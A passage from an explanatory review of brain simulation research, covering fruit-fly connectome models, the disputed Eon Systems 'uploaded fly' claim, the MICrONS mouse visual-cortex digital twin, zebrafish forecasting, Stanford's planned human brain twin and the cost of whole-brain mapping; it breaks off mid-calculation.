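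The same applies to the hope of studying Alzheimer's disease or epilepsy on a simulated cortex. A model used as an instrument has to be accurate for the question at hand, and one without learning or neuromodulators is a poor guide to a disease that involves either. Defending the model as an instrument is therefore sound for some questions, but researchers have to justify it separately for each. This defence also means giving up the claim that the model is an emulation or a route to AI.

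### Whether computing power is still the limit

These projects also support the view that computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a brain, though the best evidence is for simple neurons. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, estimated that the Fudan run included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the power of a machine capable of 10^18 calculations per second. They concluded that the largest computers were roughly powerful enough to model every synapse. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10^16 calculations per second, only about 1 percent of LineShine's measured speed. Moving spikes and synapse data around the machine is a bigger problem than the arithmetic.

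In Germany, Diesmann is planning a simulation the size of the human cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) estimated from smaller runs with randomly connected neurons that the machine could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports Diesmann's view that large networks can do things that small ones cannot. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex objected that matching the brain's size does not amount to simulating the brain. Even if Diesmann is right about size, Nowotny would still have a point, because a bigger computer does not reveal how a real cortex is wired.

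More detailed neurons take longer to simulate. The human cortex has about 2,100 times as many neurons as the Fugaku model. If speed depended only on the number of neurons and the power of the machine, LineShine would take nearly four hours to simulate one second of activity in a human cortex at the Fugaku model's level of detail.

A model that learned would also need more memory, because it would have to store its synapses instead of regenerating them. In a small test of CerebroSim, storing them took about three times as much memory. LineShine might have room for this, since CerebroSim's full model fits on about a fifth of it. Time would be a more serious problem, because at the Fudan model's best speed, a simulated brain would need 65 years of computing to gain one year of experience.

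Faster computers would solve that problem but not the lack of data. Arkhipov's team has a working simulation of a mouse's cortex but still has no map of one. He said that adding learning, neuromodulators and realistic senses to the model would take much more data than anyone has, although researchers could already try some approximations.

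## The fruit fly: from a complete map to a moving simulation

Blue Brain and its successors ran enormous simulations without a map of the tissue they were simulating. Fruit fly researchers have had a map since October 2024, when the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain. Within a year and a half, the startup Eon Systems had attached a model based on that map to a virtual body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

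### A female brain and a male nervous system

The best earlier map of an adult fly, the hemibrain, covered only part of the brain. It had about 20,000 largely intact neurons and 14 million synapses between them, compared with FlyWire's 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. FlyWire also added regions that mattered at least as much as the higher totals, including both optic lobes, which process vision, and the suboesophageal zone, where taste signals arrive and most of the head's motor neurons have branches. Researchers could now trace a complete path from a taste cell to the neuron that moves the mouthparts.

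The map took six years, according to the McGovern Institute, and it still has gaps. Only about 42 percent of the roughly 130 million synapses that software detected join two proofread neurons. Most of the missing synapses are on fine twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. The software also reports some synapses that do not exist, so Dorkenwald and colleagues usually count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections. The strong connections largely match those in the hemibrain, which came from a different fly, so a map of one fly is a reasonable guide to others.

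The male map appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026. Троицкий вариант reports that it contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million synaptic connections. Because the map includes the nerve cord, researchers can follow commands from the brain to the circuits that move the legs and wings.

It also allowed a detailed comparison of the sexes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a company blog post, reports that 8,069 types of neuron are the same in both sexes, 138 differ, 289 occur only in males and 71 only in females. The post also reports that proofreading took 44 person-years and that 40.1 percent of synaptic connections are between two proofread neurons, which makes the male map about as incomplete as FlyWire's.

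### One equation for every neuron

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an early release of the FlyWire map into a running model, adding as little as possible. That release had 127,400 proofread neurons. Most of the neurons still missing were light-sensing cells in the eyes, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

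Each neuron i has a voltage v_i and an input g_i, which follow the same rules throughout the brain:

dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

When neuron j fires, the input to neuron i jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds:

g_i → g_i + w_ji,  where w_ji = (±1) × (synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The voltage rests at −52 millivolts. If it reaches −45, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. Without new input, the voltage decays over T = 20 milliseconds and the input over τ = 5 milliseconds. Shiu and colleagues took all these constants except the 0.275 from earlier experiments and models.

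The sign of each connection comes from the sending neuron's predicted transmitter. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. They also treated the 7 percent of neurons that use dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, which is crude because these chemicals can change how a whole circuit behaves.

In the model, when a resting neuron receives one spike through a connection of ten synapses, its input jumps by 2.75 millivolts, but its voltage rises by only about 0.43 millivolts before the signal fades. Firing requires a rise of 7 millivolts, so a single spike would need about 160 synapses to set off a resting neuron, and most connections in the map have fewer than ten. In practice, a neuron fires when many spikes reach it close together, so the pattern of connections largely determines where a signal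 goes.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment, the rostrum. To simulate this reflex, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing cells on one side fire at random times, at an average rate they controlled. All the other neurons started silent.

The spikes raised the voltage of the neurons that the sugar cells contact. Some of those neurons reached the threshold and passed the signal on, and MN9 eventually fired. Across the entire brain, 45 neurons responded when the sugar cells fired 10 times a second, and 455 responded when they fired 200 times a second.

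MN9's response was partly built in, because Shiu and colleagues had chosen 0.275 millivolts so that sugar cells firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate. But one value for the whole brain cannot specify which neurons take part. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real wiring and in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar on one side also produced a stronger response in the MN9 on the other side, which fits the way a real fly bends its proboscis towards food.

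Next, they switched on the 200 most active neurons one at a time, then silenced each in turn while the sugar cells fired. The model predicted that 47 neurons respond to sugar and can each make MN9 fire on their own. For 14 of these, silencing the neuron reduced MN9's response to sugar by at least a fifth.

### How the predictions did in living flies

Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar and that eight of them can activate MN9.

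For a larger test, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched the rostrum. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the rostrum extend, and 10 did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 made the rostrum extend.

That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 percent. However, most of these neuron types do not move the rostrum, so guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 percent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that do move it, with only one false alarm.

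Shiu and colleagues checked 164 predictions in all, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without the 106-type screen and its many easy negatives, the figure was 84 percent. Raising or lowering the one free constant by 30 percent left the overall accuracy between 85 and 88 percent, so the result did not depend on a lucky choice of its value.

The model's most impressive predictions were ones researchers probably would not have guessed. One group of taste cells, named Ir94e after a receptor they carry, had seemed to attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model correctly predicted that these cells would instead discourage feeding, though not enough to overcome a very sweet stimulus.

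The model also did well on a different reflex, in which a fly cleans its antennae after something touches them. Two groups of touch-sensing cells connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. Those counts suggest that both groups should activate the neuron, but the model predicted that only the first would do so strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. In the simulation, the second group also excited three inhibitory neurons that cancelled its effect, so simulating the connectome gave a more accurate prediction than counting the direct synapses alone.

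The model's failures suggest what it leaves out. Phantom neurons make real flies extend the proboscis, but they had no such effect in the model. They probably inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would release the feeding circuit. The model cannot reproduce this because its neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also missed the role of Usnea neurons. When the team blocked the production of neuropeptides in these neurons, flies behaved as if the neurons had been silenced. Their signals may therefore partly bypass the synapses, as many do in the worm.

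Some of the model's successes also depend on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons, though in flies it can also excite them. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 percent. They also don't expect the model's exact firing rates to be right. The 91 percent figure is mostly based on simpler predictions, such as whether a neuron responds and whether activating or silencing it changes a reflex.

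### Letting a task fill in the missing constants

Giving every neuron the same properties works less well for vision, partly because many neurons in the fly's early visual system do not spike. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues kept the wiring fixed and used machine learning to find the unmeasured constants.

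They modelled the circuits that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. These circuits repeat across the eye, so the team combined partial maps of the optic lobe into one pattern and tiled it across the field of view. If neuron i belongs to type a and neuron j to type b, the model is roughly:

τ_a · dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_a + Σ_j σ_ab · α_ab · N_ij · max(0, V_j) + light_i

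The number of synapses, N_ij, comes from the connectome, and the sign σ_ab comes from data on which genes the cells use. Training sets the response time τ_a and resting voltage V_a of each neuron type, and the strength α_ab of a single synapse between two types. Because all neurons of a type share their values, there were only 734 numbers to find, compared with more than a million without the connectome.

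The team showed the model video clips and trained it to estimate optic flow, meaning how fast and in which direction each part of the image is moving. A small additional network turned the neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only one moment of activity at a time, so the modelled neurons had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from flies.

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions from different starting values and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experimenters already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark. The group's median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single version was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons detect motion, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to dark ones.

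The models needed both the map and training on the task to predict well. With the real wiring but random constants, they still predicted light and dark preferences well, but did poorly on the direction of motion. When the team trained models using only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, the predictions were poor.

The map and the task together did not determine how every neuron would respond. One subtype of T4 responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in some of the 50 versions, preferred downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average task errors for these three groups were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The correct group did best, but the differences were so small that choosing between mechanisms on performance alone would be risky. One recording from that neuron would rule out the wrong versions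 and also determine the predictions for two of the neurons that feed into it.

This method also requires knowing what a circuit is for. Motion detection suits the method because scientists have studied it for decades. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, sees some promise in such work but says the challenge is to extend it to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.

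In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the connectome of the whole fly brain as the fixed structure of an artificial network and trained it to control a virtual fly's movements. This is closer to AI engineering than to emulation. Testing whether the fly's wiring helps requires comparing it with other networks that get the same training.

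### What Eon Systems built

Eon's March 2026 video shows a virtual fly following taste cues towards slices of banana. It stops to clean off imaginary dust, walks on and starts to eat, while dots representing its neurons flicker beside it. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, described the fly as a real uploaded animal in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026).

Two days later the company published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Eon had combined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model with NeuroMechFly, an existing virtual body with 87 joints. Shiu now leads Eon's engineering. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, reads a few of its output neurons and moves the body. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next cycle.

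The brain model and the engineers contributed different parts of each behaviour:

| Behaviour | From the connectome-based model | From the engineered body and its links |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | The path from taste cells to MN9 | The virtual food and the movement of the mouthparts |
| Grooming | The path from touch cells in the antennae to neurons that trigger cleaning | The virtual dust and the movements of the forelegs |
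| Walking | Activity in a neuron linked to forward speed | The conversion of that activity into speed, and all coordination of the six legs |
| Turning | Activity in two types of neuron linked to steering | How sharply the body turns for a given level of activity |
| Seeing | Activity in visual neurons | Little effect on behaviour so far; Eon calls the activity somewhat "decorative" |

The walking controller had learned to imitate real flies before Eon connected the brain. Eon's model includes none of the about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a living fly. It also reads only a handful of the 1,303 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon chose some of the links between brain and body by hand, and compares them to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let a driver control the car without knowing how the engine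 works.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a detailed critique, argues that a few lines of ordinary code could replace the brain model. The code would make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk, and the video would look much the same. This is a strong objection to treating the video as evidence of an upload, but it does not make the brain model worthless. Shiu and colleagues had already shown that the real wiring carries a signal from sugar to MN9 and that shuffled wiring almost never does, though this evidence came before the model had a body.

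Walking is the weakest part of the case. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, says that any random network attached to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. The sphinx, in which a worm's connectome drove a fly's legs, makes this plausible. But the comparison is slightly unfair to Eon. Eon used neurons that experiments have linked to steering and speed, while the sphinx's makers trained a network to translate from worm neurons that have nothing to do with legs.

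An obvious test is to scramble the connectome and see which of the virtual fly's behaviours disappear. Eon has not published such a test. Reviewers of the sphinx paper by Brunton and colleagues supported its criticism of Eon, but pointed out that it lacked the same kind of test. One reviewer also noted that a worm's nervous system produces rhythms for crawling, so the trained network may have used a real biological rhythm to make the fly walk.

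Eon or anyone else could use newer maps to build a better simulation. The male map includes the missing nerve cord. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map shows many local circuits working together to coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea of centralised control. If that is right, a model with a detailed brain and a ready-made body leaves out much of what controls the animal.

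### Where the 91 percent comes from

Andregg wrote that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", which sounds like the result of comparing its behaviour with a real fly's. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), the Harvard neurobiologist Alexander Bates complained that Eon's technical post did not explain the figure. He also said that the virtual fly does not fly.

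Троицкий вариант traces the number to the 164 predictions in Shiu's 2024 paper. They concerned feeding and antennal grooming in a model without a body. The figure therefore does not measure how well the virtual fly walks, turns or finds food, and many of the correct predictions it counts were that a neuron would do nothing.

In its first announcement, reposted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, Eon instead said that Shiu's model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. That figure does not appear in Shiu's paper, but it matches the model's 101 correct predictions out of 106 in the proboscis screen. Always answering "no" in that screen would have scored 87 percent.

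Criticism also came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warned the field against "Science by Press Release". Andregg stood by his claim and told The Verge that there are different levels of uploading. Shiu told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. By mid-October 2026, Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the combined system.

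### Reflexes without learning

Neither Shiu's model nor Eon's fly learns, and Andregg acknowledged that the fly cannot form long-term memories. Eon's fly also has no hunger, so it responds to the hundredth drop of sugar as it did to the first. A real fly stops eating when it is full and can remember for days which smell came with food. The visual model's makers adjusted it during training with a method borrowed from AI, but once trained, it does not learn from what it sees.

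Adding a learning rule would help, but a good one may need more than a single fly's map. Flies learn about smells in a structure called the mushroom body, and Dorkenwald and colleagues report that its main neurons vary a lot between individuals. One fly's wiring is therefore a poorer guide to other flies in this region than in the circuits for feeding.

The fly is the best evidence so far that a connectome can be useful soon after it is finished. An atlas of how the worm's neurons affect one another came 37 years after the worm's map, whereas Shiu's model came out on the same day as the FlyWire map. Kurzweil had expected working models to follow quickly once the data existed, and for these reflexes they did. But the modellers also relied on decades of experiments that had identified the taste cells and motor neurons and measured the electrical constants. They could check their results because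 geneticists had bred flies in which light activates a single type of neuron.

The models mostly predict short, inborn paths from a sense to a movement, and wiring plus simple rules is enough to get many of those right. General intelligence requires an animal or machine to handle tasks that evolution or its designers did not prepare it for, and none of the fly models does that. The visual model comes closest to an AI system, since it performs a useful task on realistic computer-generated video, but engineers already had programs that estimate optic flow. Lappalainen and colleagues used AI methods to learn about the fly, and those methods work without the fly's wiring.

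## The mouse visual cortex: predicting activity from recordings

The fly models predicted activity from a wiring diagram, but in the mouse's visual cortex, researchers have had more success starting from recorded activity. They recorded thousands of neurons and trained an artificial network to predict the recordings without any wiring data. They also mapped the wiring in one piece of the same tissue, so they can examine what the map added.

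### A cubic millimetre, recorded and then mapped

In 1979 Francis Crick said neuroscientists could not hope for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", along with the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) came fairly close. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presented the data, which come from a single mouse.

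The mouse was genetically modified so that its excitatory neurons glowed when active. Experimenters held its head still under a microscope, let it walk on a treadmill and showed it videos. They ran 14 sessions within a week, each with about 84 minutes of film clips, sports footage, computer-generated journeys and artificial patterns. They also tracked its running, eye movements and pupil size.

The team then sent the mouse from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston to the Allen Institute in Seattle, where a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices. People watched the machine in shifts, day and night, for 12 days. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices over about six months, and software at Princeton University traced the cells.

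| What the dataset contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons with recorded activity | about 75,909 |
| Cells of all kinds in the mapped tissue | more than 200,000 |
| Neurons separated from their neighbours in the images | 84,035 |
| Synapses that software detected | 524 million |
| Neurons that experts matched between the recordings and the map | 15,439 |
| Neurons with proofread axons | 1,433 |

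The team never recorded all 75,909 neurons at once, and an average session captured about 8,000. They also did not record the inhibitory neurons, although these are in the map.

The map is also unfinished. Fewer than 2 percent of the separated neurons have a proofread axon, and many of those axons are still incomplete. Correcting one takes 100 to 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so a single axon can take from a day to two weeks. The software did much better on the branches that receive signals. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron, it was right 99 percent of the time.

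### How the digital twin works

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, built the digital twin. It takes in a video and the mouse's behaviour, and predicts how active each recorded neuron will be from moment to moment. It has four parts:

1. The first uses eye tracking to work out how the video looked from the mouse's position.
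2. The second turns running speed and pupil size into a description of how active and attentive the mouse was.
3. A large shared network, called the core, combines the two and describes each place in the scene with a list of visual features.
4. The last part predicts each neuron's activity from the features at one place in the scene.

If h(p, t) is the list of features at place p and time t, the prediction for neuron i is roughly:

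r̂_i(t) = w_i · h(p_i, t)

Training finds the place p_i that each neuron responds to and the weights w_i that describe the features it responds to. The MICrONS twin has 512 of these weights per neuron.

Wang and colleagues trained all four parts together. The training procedure compared the predictions with the recorded activity r_i(t) and adjusted the network to reduce the total error:

L = Σ_i Σ_t [ r̂_i(t) − r_i(t) · log r̂_i(t) ]

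This formula suits signals that come from random events such as spikes, and its error is smallest when the model predicts a neuron's average response. It worked 9.6 percent better than the more familiar method of squaring the differences.

An experimenter can keep a mouse under a microscope for only about an hour at a time, which yields too little data to train a large network well. Wang and colleagues therefore trained one core on eight mice, using more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons. For each new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the other three parts. This works because neurons in different mice respond to similar features, so the model has to learn only what is specific to the new animal.

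### Accuracy on new mice and new kinds of video

A real neuron responds a little differently each time the mouse sees the same clip, so even a perfect model could not predict every recording exactly. Wang and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the model's correlation with the recordings by the best correlation a perfect model could achieve:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

A score of 1 means that the model predicts everything predictable.

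For each of four new mice, the twin needed less than 30 minutes of recordings to score above 0.65 for the median neuron on natural videos not used in its training. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour.

The twin was trained only on natural videos, but it also predicted responses to still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and clouds of drifting dots. For drifting striped patches, its score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while the single-mouse models again needed more than an hour. Researchers could also use the twin to measure what individual neurons prefer. Among the neurons most sensitive to the angle of an edge, the simulated neuron's preferred angle was typically within 4 degrees of the real neuron's.

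These results are impressive, but a score of 0.65 means the model explains only about 42 percent of the predictable variation, estimated roughly by squaring the score. The scores for the MICrONS mouse ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across sessions, or about 34 to 58 percent.

The new kinds of video test generalisation, because the model could not have memorised the neural responses to them. But in every test the mouse watched a screen with its head held still and had no task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the twin covers only parts of the visual system during passive viewing, and want to extend the approach to animals that move freely.

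### What the wiring map added

The twin's predictions do not use the map. The recordings did, however, provide a little information about the anatomy. A simple classifier given only a neuron's 512 weights could identify which of four visual areas the neuron was in 68 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. It could identify the neuron's type, out of 11 cell types, 32 percent of the time, against 9 percent by chance. These classifications are far too inaccurate to replace microscopy.

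The map was most useful for finding out which neurons connect. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, traced the connections from 148 neurons to 4,811 others. They showed the twin 250 new video clips and calculated how similarly each pair of neurons responded. Then they compared three groups:

- pairs joined by a synapse;
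- pairs whose branches came within five thousandths of a millimetre of each other but formed no synapse;
- pairs in the same region whose branches never came that close.

Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to connect, even after accounting for how close the neurons' branches ran. Pairs with more similar responses also tended to have larger synapses. The twin let them separate the features a neuron responds to from where in the scene it responds to them, and only similarity in features predicted synapses beyond what closeness explained. Neurons that received signals from the same cell also responded more alike than the pattern in connected pairs would predict.

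This is the sort of principle that Kurzweil hoped brain mapping would reveal. But Ding and colleagues also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, and those networks developed both patterns without any brain data. Removing connections between similar units damaged the networks' performance more than removing random connections did. The map helped show that brains and artificial networks share a feature, but engineers did not need it to build networks with that feature.

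Wang and colleagues do not report a version of the twin that used the wiring, so their work does not show whether a map would improve its predictions. The map and the twin are already useful together, because researchers can show the twin new images after the mouse has died and compare the predicted responses with the wiring of the same cells, as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* does.

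### Forecasting a whole fish brain

The mouse twin receives new video at every moment, so it never has to predict for long without fresh input. Forecasting a brain's future activity from its past activity is harder, because errors can compound when a model uses its own predictions as input. If each one-second step increases the error by 10 percent, the error after 30 seconds is 1.1^30, or about 17, times its original size.

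The benchmark *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests this across the entire brain of a larval zebrafish. The researchers chose this animal because it is transparent and is the only vertebrate in which the whole brain can currently be recorded cell by cell. They filmed one fish's brain while showing the fish a range of visual scenes. They set the forecast length at up to 30 seconds, so that figure doesn't measure how long forecasts stay accurate.

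The fish is especially interesting because the team is also reconstructing the wiring of the brain they recorded, which nobody has done before for a whole vertebrate brain. Once the wiring is ready, researchers could train one model on the recordings alone and another on the recordings plus the connectome. If the second model predicted activity clearly better, especially in conditions absent from its training, that would be good evidence that the connectome adds information that the recordings lack. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that software had traced the neurons in several larval zebrafish brains and that proofreading was under way.

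### What good predictions leave open

Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that models of brain activity will keep improving with more data, as language models have. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) lists Meta, Stanford University and the brain-implant company Neuralink among those that have released or started building such models this year. It reports a published debate between Bing Wen Brunton, one of the researchers behind the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault about whether a model that predicts brain activity also helps explain it.

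A simple example shows why it might not. Suppose two neurons, A and B, are always active together. A might drive B, B might drive A, or a third neuron that nobody recorded might drive both. A model can predict B from A equally well in all three cases. The difference appears only when an experimenter silences A. If A drives B, B goes quiet; in the other two cases it carries on. In the notation of causal inference, recordings reveal the first of these quantities but an experimenter needs the second:

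P(B | A is silent)  and  P(B | do(A is silent))

More recordings of the same kind may not solve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings often cannot determine a model's settings uniquely.

Human brain models have the same weakness. The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* describes models of 6,986 people's brains, each with 90 regions. Researchers adjusted each model to match the person's functional MRI scans. For 2,018 of these people, personalised models fitted the scans 12 percent better on average than group models. The models' settings were also weakly related to the amount of grey matter in each region, a measure the researchers had not used for fitting. This suggests the models capture something biological, but different combinations of causes could still produce the same scan.

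The mouse twin is even less suited to predicting what happens when someone interferes with the brain. Each simulated neuron takes its activity directly from the shared core, not from other neurons, so deleting one would not change the rest. In Shiu's fly model, by contrast, silencing one neuron could weaken the response of another, and researchers could check the result in living flies. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, compares the mouse twin to a flight simulator. The twin does let researchers try out new scenes, but it cannot show how losing one neuron affects the others, whereas a good flight simulator can show the effects of an engine failure.

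The twin can predict the effects of a different intervention, changing what the mouse sees. Researchers can use it to search many images for the one it predicts will excite a neuron most, then show that image to a living mouse. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used twins to screen more than a million images per neuron. Its main conclusions rest on predicted responses, but it cites several earlier studies that confirmed such predictions in living animals.

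Memory and learning are harder to capture. The twin can use the last few moments of a video, but its weights stay fixed after training. If a mouse learned that a certain pattern meant food and its visual neurons began to respond differently, the twin would have to be retrained on new recordings. An hour of responses to videos also contains almost no information about what the mouse remembers.

A model can learn much as animals do without a complete connectome and without being fitted to recordings. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes one that a team from Dartmouth, MIT and Stony Brook University built from general knowledge of how small circuits and brain chemicals work. It learned to sort patterns of dots into two categories with almost the same erratic progress as laboratory animals. It also led the team to notice a group of neurons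 behaving unexpectedly in their existing animal data. This is an early result on a simple task, and some of the researchers have founded a company to sell such models. The model could learn because its makers gave it rules for learning, which the mouse twin's makers never tried to do.

These results give mixed support to functional modelling. For his lower estimate of the computing power AI needs, Kurzweil assumed that engineers could reproduce what a brain region computes without copying its cells. The twin's results suggest that this is partly possible for the visual cortex of a mouse watching a screen. But vision is a favourable case, because experimenters can choose exactly what the animal is shown. The input to a region involved in planning is mostly activity from other parts of the brain, which nobody can set at will or record completely.

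Even a perfect digital twin of the visual cortex would not be an AI system, because it would predict how neurons respond to a scene but not choose an action. The methods used to build the mouse twin came from AI, as did those used for the model of the fly's visual system.

### A digital twin of the human brain

Andreas Tolias, who helped lead the mouse work and is now at Stanford, expects researchers to build digital twins of at least parts of the human brain. On 2 November 2026, Stanford announced an attempt to model the whole human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford would not disclose the amount.

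Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten rounds of experiments, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first, people will watch and listen to scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. The plan uses two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine can locate activity to within about a millimetre, but it is slow because it tracks blood. A wearable helmet detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce and can follow them by the millisecond but cannot locate them well.

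The team's boldest idea is that a model made to match both kinds of scan and people's behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than either scanner can, and they hope it will rival recordings from inside the skull. There is some logic to this. If one instrument shows that the activity of two neurons adds up to 10, the individual values could be almost anything, but if a second shows that they differ by 2, the values must be 6 and 4.

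A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and two scanners provide far too few measurements to separate them. The rest of the detail would have to come from assumptions built into the model. The team also plans to use the scanners one after the other, so the approach relies on a person's brain responding in much the same way both times. Comparisons with recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains could show whether the extra detail is real.

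The Transmitter reported that questions remain about the project's feasibility and scientific usefulness. Guiding treatment seems especially difficult. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), the Stanford researcher Daniel Yamins asks where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. That is a question about causes, and recordings of people watching scenes and doing tasks may not answer it unless the team also collects data from stimulated or diseased brains.

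The team plans to test the model on conditions left out of its training, on other groups' data and against simpler models, and to release its data and models publicly. These are sensible safeguards against mistaking a good fit for understanding. When Chan reported on the project on 11 November, it was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants, so there are no results yet.

### Measurement as the limit

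Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a 2026 review that measurement, more than computing power, limits how faithful a digital twin of a human brain can be. They propose ranking models by how much biological data constrains them instead of by how many neurons they contain, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. The resolution of the measurements matters, as do how much of the brain they cover and whether researchers can repeat them as the brain changes.

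By this standard, a network with 86 billion neurons and statistically generated wiring could rank below a much smaller model that fits good recordings. That ranking seems right if the model is meant to represent a particular person.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining detailed electron microscopy of small samples, statistical maps of cell types and connections over larger areas, and MRI scans of the person being modelled, rather than waiting for a scanner that can measure everything. *Chcą stworzyć cyfrowego bliźniaka mózgu*, an article about the review in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes how these digital twins of the brain might develop. Today's mostly static models would give way to models that researchers update with new data, and eventually to systems that continually compare themselves with the living brain and correct their mistakes.

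The combination is practical and may be enough to predict how a seizure spreads. But typical wiring would leave out a particular patient's memories, as it did in the generated cortex models.

The Warwick researchers also hope that digital twins will lead to AI that perceives and adapts better. The measurement limit matters much less for this goal, because an AI system does not have to match any particular living person. It would be enough to measure a few brains well and find a principle that engineers can use. A complete map of one mouse brain could serve that purpose, even though electron microscopy destroys the brain and so can capture it only once.

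## Mapping a whole mouse brain, and then a human one

If human-level AI required a complete map of a mammal's brain, the speed of mapping would determine when it arrived. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped so far at the level of synapses is the MICrONS cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the whole. In 2023 specialists expected a map of a whole mouse brain to cost billions of dollars. Some now think $100 million could be enough, mostly because they expect software to take over work that people do by hand.

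### The 2023 estimate

The plan usually cited for mapping an entire mouse brain is *Scaling up connectomics*, from Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, gives the main figures. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Correcting the software's tracing errors would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The images would fill about 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes), and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

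The imaging figures are easy to check. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At 10 nanometres in each direction, that is 5 × 10^17 image points, or voxels, and one byte for each gives 500 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a modern electron microscope with 91 beams records about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for interruptions. Twenty of them would need:

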